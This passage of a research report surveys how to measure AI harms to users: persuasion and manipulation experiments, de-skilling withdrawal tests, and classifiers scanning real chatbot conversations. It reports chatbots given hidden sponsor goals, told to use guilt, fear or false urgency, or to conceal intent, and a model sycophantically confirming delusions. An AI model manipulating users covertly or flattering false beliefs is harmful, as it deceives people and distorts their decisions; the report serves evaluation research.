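*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 56,283 conversations with real people to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The drop in accuracy was much smaller than the simulations might lead us to fear, but the experiment selected replies for persuasion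 rather than approval, so it doesn't show what training on real users' approval would do.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Counting a model's attempts at manipulation is easier than measuring their effect on people, because it only requires reading the model's output. The DarkBench benchmark tests for behaviour such as flattery and tricks that keep users talking. Other benchmarks put the model in a text-based game or a conversation with a simulated user. Akbulut and colleagues point out that none of these tests can show whether a real person would have been manipulated.

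A Google DeepMind study measured both attempts at manipulation and their effects. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

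For the policy conversations, another language model counted eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

The researchers checked this automated judge against human ratings of 499 replies.

In the policy discussions, at least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour in those discussions, although both did better than the cards on most measures. In the other subjects, the model told to manipulate had more influence on some measures. It strengthened more people's existing views about investments and reversed more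 people's views about supplements.

In their smaller trial, Sabour and colleagues likewise found that an assistant with only a hidden goal could sway decisions as effectively as one that also used established psychological tactics.

The DeepMind study also compared individual conversations. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it attacked other people or groups. The model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires.

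A count of tactics also depends on which tactics it includes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and instructed some chatbots to promote them. These chatbots nearly always gave sponsored books glowing praise, so the praise couldn't explain why some people chose a sponsored book and others didn't. People were more likely to choose one when the chatbot added warnings to its descriptions of the other books or described them flatly.

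These are correlations too, but they suggest a gap in the list of eight. A sponsored model could steer a doctor just by describing the alternative test in one dull sentence. To catch this, the evaluator has to compare how the model treats each option, including how much it writes about each one.

### Measuring changed minds and changed behaviour

Most of the largest experiments measure persuasion in general. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. After a conversation, people were on average 9.4 points closer to the model's side on a 100-point scale than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

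Models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a percentage point.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

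The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had also practised against it. People could hardly tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

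Not all of this is manipulation. Someone who hears 20 accurate facts and changes their mind may have reasoned well. But a model that piles up claims because they persuade, whether or not they are true, is indifferent in Klenk's sense, and counting guilt trips would not detect this. Evaluators should check the model's claims as well as its tactics. They could also correct the false claims afterwards and measure how much of the change in opinion remains.

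These effects fade, though not completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people in Britain to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, a conversation with a model raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. A hospital that worries about doctors ordering a sponsor's test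 should therefore count orders, because what doctors say about the test in a survey may not match what they order.

### Revealing the goal

In the invented study, researchers randomly assign 600 doctors to three groups of 200, and each doctor discusses one patient with the model. With a neutral model, 30% of doctors order the sponsor's test. When the model has the sponsor's hidden goal, 45% order it. When doctors know about the goal, 33% do.

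The 15-point difference between 30% and 45% is the effect of giving the model the sponsor's goal. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. Some of this effect may not be manipulation, because a model promoting a test may mention good reasons for ordering it that a neutral model overlooks.

The figure was 45% when doctors didn't know about the goal and 33% when they did, so 12 points of the 15-point effect, or 80%, depended on their not knowing. This is the most direct evidence that doctors would reject the influence if they saw it. The remaining three points could reflect good arguments, pressure that works even when disclosed, or chance. The confidence interval for that remaining difference runs from about −6 to 12 points, so the study can't show whether any effect persisted after disclosure.

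The 12 points may also overstate the manipulation, because doctors who learn about a sponsor may reject good advice along with bad. Suppose a panel of specialists, who don't know which model each doctor used, decides that 40 of every 100 patients need the test.

| Tests ordered per 100 patients | Neutral model | Hidden goal | Disclosed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| For patients who needed it | 24 | 29 | 22 |
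| For patients who didn't | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 30 | 45 | 33 |

Here disclosure prevented five unnecessary tests but also seven necessary ones. Doctors ordered fewer necessary tests than with the neutral model, and nearly twice as many unnecessary ones. The total looks close to normal only because these errors partly cancel out. To test for overcorrection directly, the researchers could tell a fourth group that the neutral model has a sponsor, and debrief them afterwards. If orders fell below 30%, the announcement alone would be discouraging doctors from ordering tests.

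Experiments with real disclosures have had mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Some saw a notice quoting the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal. The book experiment used a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products.

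| | Neutral chatbot | Hidden goal | Disclosed goal | Share of the effect that disclosure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study: ordered the test | 30% | 45% | 33% | 80% |
| Salvi and colleagues: chose a sponsored book | 26.8% | 61.2% | 55.5% | 17%, which could be chance |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: movement toward the policy | Not tested | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | About half |

The notice may have worked better because it described what the chatbot would argue and how, while the label only showed which books had a sponsor. But the tasks were also very different, and people may not mind someone steering their choice of a free book. Pointing out tactics during the conversation may do more than either. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), this cut the change in belief from 15.3 points to 3.3.

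Neither experiment can show how much good advice people rejected. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the notice made people argue back more, feel colder toward the chatbot and support stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. These reactions could be healthy scrutiny, overcorrection or both.

Salvi and colleagues tested in another way whether people would reject the influence. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, and by 3.2 points where it had only listed sponsored books first. Most people who had kept their book kept it again. This was a weak test, though, because people who felt steered might have wanted a different book,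 and the offer didn't let them switch to one.

As with the opinionated writing assistants, few people noticed the influence. Only 22.3% of people whose chatbot promoted books without a label reported any bias. A chatbot instructed to hide its intent was less persuasive, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% reported bias.

### What happens in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. In everyday use, it may never happen. To test this, Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a custom chatbot. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly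 persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the single conversation by about 21.

The covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. This rarity only partly explains the small effect, since the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among users who did see a mention. A passing mention is a weaker argument than a whole conversation, and some of the effect had probably faded by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the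 open conversation immediately. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is good news about covert political persuasion in everyday chats, but it is weaker evidence about AI thought partners. A doctor who asks a model which test to order has raised the sponsor's topic herself, so the model doesn't have to wait for an opening or change the subject. The book experiment, which found a large effect, is closer to her situation. An evaluator should therefore find out how often people bring the model a decision that somebody else wants to influence.

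### What the law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

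The invented study would provide only part of the evidence for a case under this article. The sponsor's instruction shows a purpose, and the 15-point difference shows that doctors made different decisions. Somebody would still have to show that the unnecessary tests were likely to do significant harm, for example by leading to needless surgery. A case could be harder to make if the model had learned to manipulate from user approval, because nobody would have chosen the technique, even though the article covers effects as well as aims. The ban might not cover failed attempts.

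Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a prominent label disclosing this made practically no difference to how far the chatbot moved people's opinions. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one that saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI.

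## Measuring de-skilling: what can the person still do without the model?

Using a model can make a doctor worse at diagnosing patients by herself, even if the model never steers her or makes a mistake. To detect this, an evaluator has to test her without the model.

### How a skill weakens

The simplest cause of de-skilling is lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to delegate a task may be reasonable, even efficient, but many such decisions together erode the skill.

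A model also tends to remove the difficult parts of a task, which may be the parts people learn most from. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on psychological research into "desirable difficulties". Recalling information, monitoring one's work and correcting errors make practice feel harder, but often make the learning last longer. A doctor who sees a case, reads a model's diagnosis and agrees with it hasn't had to search her memory for possible causes or find out that her first idea was wrong.

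Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that getting used to a model finishing tasks in seconds may also change people's sense of how long work should take. Working alone would then feel like more effort than before, so people would hand over more work, which would shift their expectations further. People who rarely work alone may also never find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper's experiments didn't test either directly.

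### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer trying

A low score without the model can mean that someone has lost the skill, never learned it (never-skilling), or still has it but no longer makes the effort.

A person's earlier scores can reveal a loss of skill, but detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with other people. Suppose a medical student scores 40 before a year of working with a model and 45 after it. If classmates who worked without the model went from 40 to 60, she has missed out on 15 points of learning, but a before-and-after comparison of her own scores would show only her improvement.

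Something like this may have happened in a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). All three groups got better at solving the puzzles unaided. The average gain was 1.95 points for people without AI, 1.66 for those who could get AI help at a high cost, and 1.32 for those who could get it at a low cost. The evidence is weak because the difference between the no-AI and low-cost groups passed only a lenient statistical test.

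The evaluator needs to measure effort separately. They can record how long people spend on each case and how often they give up, and can offer a random half of them a bonus for right answers. If a doctor returns to her old score when offered the bonus, she had stopped trying. She has probably lost some of the skill if she tries hard and still falls short.

### The withdrawal test

In the invented study, the hospital could test for de-skilling in five steps.

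1. Before anyone has the model, all the doctors diagnose 100 cases unaided.
2. The hospital randomly chooses half of them to use the model for six months, while the others work without it.
3. During those months, it records how many cases each doctor diagnoses by herself and how many she hands over. Frequent handing over suggests overdependence.
4. After six months, all the doctors diagnose 100 new cases of similar difficulty, again unaided.
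5. The evaluator compares the two groups' changes.

| Invented study: right diagnoses without the model | Before | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who used the model | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Comparison group | 60 | 61 | +1 |

The two groups' changes in score differ by 7 points. The comparison group may have gained a point because the second set of cases was slightly easier, which would have helped the doctors who used the model too. Those doctors therefore scored about 7 points lower than if they had not used the model. With 50 doctors in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points in individual changes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 11 points.

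The hospital would barely notice this loss if it looked only at the doctors' results with the model. Suppose their first diagnoses are now right on 54 cases instead of 60, and they respond to the model's advice as before. Their score with the model would fall only from 78 to about 77, because they would correct most of the additional mistakes after seeing the model's advice.

Uneven dropout can bias the comparison. If the ten weakest of the 50 comparison doctors averaged 50 points and left the study, the average of those remaining would rise from 60 to 62.5 even if no one improved. Comparing each remaining doctor with her own earlier score removes most of this error. The evaluator should also report how many people left each group.

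People told to work without AI may use it anyway. In a pilot for the experiment on programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the participants told not to use AI did so. About a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

The timing of the test also affects the result. People who have just lost a helpful assistant may be annoyed or slow to readjust, which can make the harm look larger than it is. A test after only a few minutes of use can miss harm that takes months to develop. It's safest to test people soon after the model is removed and again some weeks later.

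A hospital may be unwilling to keep the model from half its doctors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a stepped-wedge design, which introduces the model to one team after another in random order. Every team eventually gets it, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The paper also proposes randomly giving some teams extra training, to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline in skill. The evaluator would have to measure what people learn from it, since an hour of training may teach less than an hour of real cases.

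### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three randomized withdrawal tests with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They removed it for the last three problems. People knew they would have to solve some problems without the assistant, but not which ones. A control group solved all 15 problems without help. Everyone could skip problems, and nobody's pay depended on their answers.

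The table shows how people did on the final three problems, which nobody had help with.

| | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

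Uneven exclusions probably inflated the gap in the first experiment. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only six of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while similar people stayed in the AI group.

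In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared and excluded those who solved none. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and was about the same (78% against 85%) among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance, so this larger, better-controlled experiment did not confirm that people gave up more often.

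Even if the difference in skipping was real, it explains only about two points of the six-point gap. If the AI group had skipped 7% of problems, like the control group, and had solved the extra problems at the same rate as the ones they attempted, they would have solved about 73%.

The second experiment was also designed to make the removal equally jarring for both groups. The control group had a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, and lost it when the AI group lost the assistant. But losing familiar examples is a much smaller shock than losing an assistant that answers every question.

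Also, only the control group's instructions encouraged people to use pen and paper and take their time. People who had worked on paper for 11 problems probably kept doing so for the last three, which could explain some of the gap.

The third experiment used reading questions like those in American college admission tests. Again, people who had used the assistant solved fewer problems unaided, and this time they also skipped significantly more. The researchers counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

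In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among people who used the assistant to get answers.

| How people in the AI group said they used it | Share of the group | Solved unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

All three groups had done about equally well on the easy problems, which suggests that asking for answers caused the harm. But people who ignored the assistant did 12 points better than the control group, even though they had no more help. They were probably more able or more motivated in ways that three easy problems couldn't reveal. The same may be true of people who asked only for hints.

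Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, and acknowledge that the effect might not last even a few hours. Adults are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in that time, so "de-skilling" is probably the wrong word. The control group had just had more practice. One of the three final fraction problems had appeared earlier in the session, which probably favoured people who had worked it out themselves.

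### People who are still learning

Experiments with learners are closer to a test of never-skilling. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some students practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a tutor version that gave hints instead of solutions, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

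| Compared with the control group | Practice problems, with AI | Later exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open version | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Students used the open version as a "crutch", in the paper's word. The tutor version seems to have prevented most of the harm. Its students' practice scores more than doubled, but they did no better in the exam than the control group. A school that judged either version by practice scores would have badly overestimated how much its students were learning.

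Shen and Tamkin found a similar effect in adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Half could ask GPT-4o, which was able to write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. (The paper calls this a 17% gap, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.)

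The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which fits the idea that difficulty helps people learn.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the model. The groups that had the model write or fix their code averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those that asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%. Each group had only two to seven people, and participants chose how to use the model, so the higher scores may reflect stronger programmers asking better questions.

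In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and about 70% did. All the students then took a supervised test without AI. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays unaided.

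Most of the AI users worked with the chatbot, typically by asking it to explain things. Only 9% mainly used it to do the work for them, and a week later their essays were no longer better than the control group's. This group probably had fewer than ten people, so the comparison is weak.

The difference from the Turkish result may come partly from what the students had to learn. A good explanation can teach someone a lot about how gene editing works, but learning to solve equations requires practice, which a chatbot takes away when it supplies the solution. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

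Longer studies mostly point to harm. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used it freely scored 11 percentage points lower. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. The study did not assign AI use at random, so other changes in these students' lives could explain some of the decline.

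*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. Participants did better with the AI's help, but the answers they gave before receiving it did not detectably improve. The study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether participants would have improved on their own.

### People who already have the skill

There is much less evidence about people who already have a skill and could lose it. Sánchez searched the clinical literature and found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, of 19 Polish endoscopists. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), compared examinations from before and after four centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the tool was on some days and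 off on others. In examinations without it, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things had also changed. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the three months before the tool arrived to 1,382 in the three months after. Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before it arrived. Perhaps their skill had fallen further than the tool could make up for. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

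The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

These doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months, so less attention seems a more natural explanation than less ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such a tool may become less motivated and less focused without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that their study had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. Those times would have helped show whether the doctors were trying less hard.

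A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with a similar AI tool, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Examinations with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
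|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from before the tool to after it. But the results for the experienced doctors are uncertain enough to allow for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The tool also hadn't helped these doctors while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. Like the Polish study, this one had no comparison group without AI.

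Another difference between the two studies is that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline might have disappeared after the tool was gone. An evaluator could check this by testing doctors without the model twice, once while they still use it on other days and again after they have stopped.

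Other results are mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors who used such a tool maintained their detection rates without it, though in *Reply to Henry and East* they warn against firm conclusions. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it.

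These tools only mark places on a screen, so the studies are limited evidence about conversations with a language model. Contractor and Reyes cite a more relevant experiment by Autor and colleagues, in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. The seniors may have known enough to learn from the assistant's drafts.

### What surveys and brain recordings can add

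Much of the research on AI and thinking uses surveys, which are much cheaper than withdrawal tests. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 584 empirical papers. Only 21 were about AI, and these relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review covered only harm, so it can't show how common harm is.

In one of the best-known surveys, Gerlich (2025) found that more frequent AI use was correlated with weaker critical thinking and more offloading of mental work. This doesn't show that AI was the cause. Lee and colleagues' survey of workers and Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of 299 students are also correlational.

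Repeated surveys have this problem too, unless they include a test. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and describes the results as skill erosion, partly because participants became less confident about checking answers. But people can become less confident while their ability stays the same, and they can fail to notice when it declines.

Interviews can at least suggest which skills to test. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a months-long study of a hospital where staff planned radiotherapy with an AI system. About six months in, staff reported getting worse at planning treatments by hand and at checking plans. A withdrawal test could start with those two tasks.

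Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. One group used a chatbot, one used a search engine and one used neither, as Chalkidis and Søgaard describe. The chatbot users showed the least brain engagement, according to Zhou. Liu and colleagues criticize the study's small sample, which makes its findings less certain. We would also expect less brain activity when a chatbot does part of the writing, even if people's ability to write was intact. Evidence of lost ability has to come from what they write without the chatbot.

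### The calculator objection

A doctor's unaided skill may not matter if a model is always available and diagnoses better than she does. Few people mind losing a skill to a calculator. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, summed up this response to the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified". One possible reply, from the same expert, is that an unsupervised AI with a bias could make mistakes on a massive scale.

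The reply depends on people needing the skill to check the tool. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test whether programmers could read code, find errors and understand the concepts, because reviewing a model's work requires all three. They left out writing code because an AI or a web search can easily fix small mistakes in it. Programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind the others at finding errors, one of the skills they would need to supervise it.

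However, people can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have produced themselves. A doctor may be able to confirm a diagnosis with a simple blood test even if she would never have thought of the disease. So the calculator objection is correct for some tasks, and making doctors keep practicing them would waste time they could spend on patients.

It is weaker for people who are still learning. Liu and colleagues point out that students need to learn fractions before algebra, even if a machine can do the fractions for them. An experienced doctor who stops diagnosing routine cases still knows what a good diagnosis looks like, but a trainee who never diagnosed them may not.

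The invented hospital can test whether the lost skill matters for checking the model's work. After the six months, it could give the comparison group a few days to get used to the model, then show both groups the model's diagnoses for new cases, with errors planted in some, and count how many errors each group catches. If both groups catch equally many, the fall from 60 to 54 has done little harm to the doctors' ability to supervise the model, though the hospital would still need some people who can diagnose alone during an outage. If the doctors who used the model catch fewer, the hospital can rely on them less to notice when the model is wrong.

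## Looking for the failures in real conversations

The hospital can run a planted-error test only on cases where nobody will act on the errors. To find out what happens in everyday use, it has to look at real conversations. Logs of these are plentiful and easy to collect, but they lack most of what the earlier measurements depended on. Nobody wrote down a diagnosis before opening the chat, and no comparison group worked without the model. For many questions, such as whether to leave a partner, nobody can say what the right answer was.

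Researchers look for signs of harm. They decide what a harmful conversation would contain, have people label a small sample, and have a language model label the rest. The reliability of the results depends on how closely the signs are linked to harm and how well the model detects them.

### Potential harm and actual harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large search of this kind, and it looked for what it calls situational disempowerment. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

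One of their examples is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A model might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about nature. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

This definition covers parts of several of the six failures. Sending the comment is overreliance, while taking on the model's priorities could be bias transfer or manipulation. De-skilling counts as disempowerment only if people need the lost skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, a sailor who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

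A transcript rarely shows what people value or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. A doctor has similar potential power over a patient, even if she never abuses it, because she controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The researchers counted harm as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

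### How the classifier worked

The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude during one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential:

- Reality distortion runs from failing to correct a minor factual error to confirming a delusion.
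- Value judgment distortion runs from occasionally asking the model's opinion to handing it all moral judgment.
- Action distortion runs from asking for input on small decisions to handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority.

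To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. In a separate check, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

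### What the conversations contained

The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

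About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis. Potential harm was more common when any of the four conditions was more pronounced. Part of this association may arise because the same model rated both the conditions and the potential harm from the same transcript.

The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those about health and about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in roughly 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for people who ask a model for personal advice.

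Reality distortion usually came from sycophancy. The model endorsed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, using words like "CONFIRMED", but it rarely invented facts. In other conversations it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote complete messages for users to send. Users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts and seldom pushed back. Some who sent the messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

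The classifier can't check facts about users' lives, though. In its instructions, one example of severe reality distortion is a user who thinks their husband is poisoning them and a model that takes this seriously and encourages them to leave at once. If the husband really is poisoning them, that advice may save their life. The rate of potential harm will include some conversations like this, where the user's belief is true.

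The missing cases of actual harm are harder to count. People who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and people who hold a false belief don't know it is false. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the rates of actual harm they measured are probably too low. That is likely, but they had only a handful of confirmed examples to test this part of the classifier on, so it may also have produced false alarms.

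### Why rare harms produce false alarms

Suppose 100,000 of a company's 100 million conversations, or one in a thousand, are severely harmful. The company's classifier flags all of them and has a specificity of 99%, meaning that it leaves 99% of harmless conversations unflagged. It wrongly flags the other 1% of the 99.9 million harmless conversations, or 999,000, so only about one in 11 flagged conversations is severely harmful.

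| Specificity | Harmful conversations flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 99,900 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 9,990 | 91% |

If the company simply counted flags, it would conclude that about 1.1% of conversations were severely harmful, 11 times the true rate.

Sharma and colleagues' classifier rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for reality distortion, so its specificity was at least 99.92% even if every one of those ratings was wrong. But the table shows that at about this specificity, half or more of the flags could still be false. Fifty hand-rated conversations are far too few to tell whether that many are.

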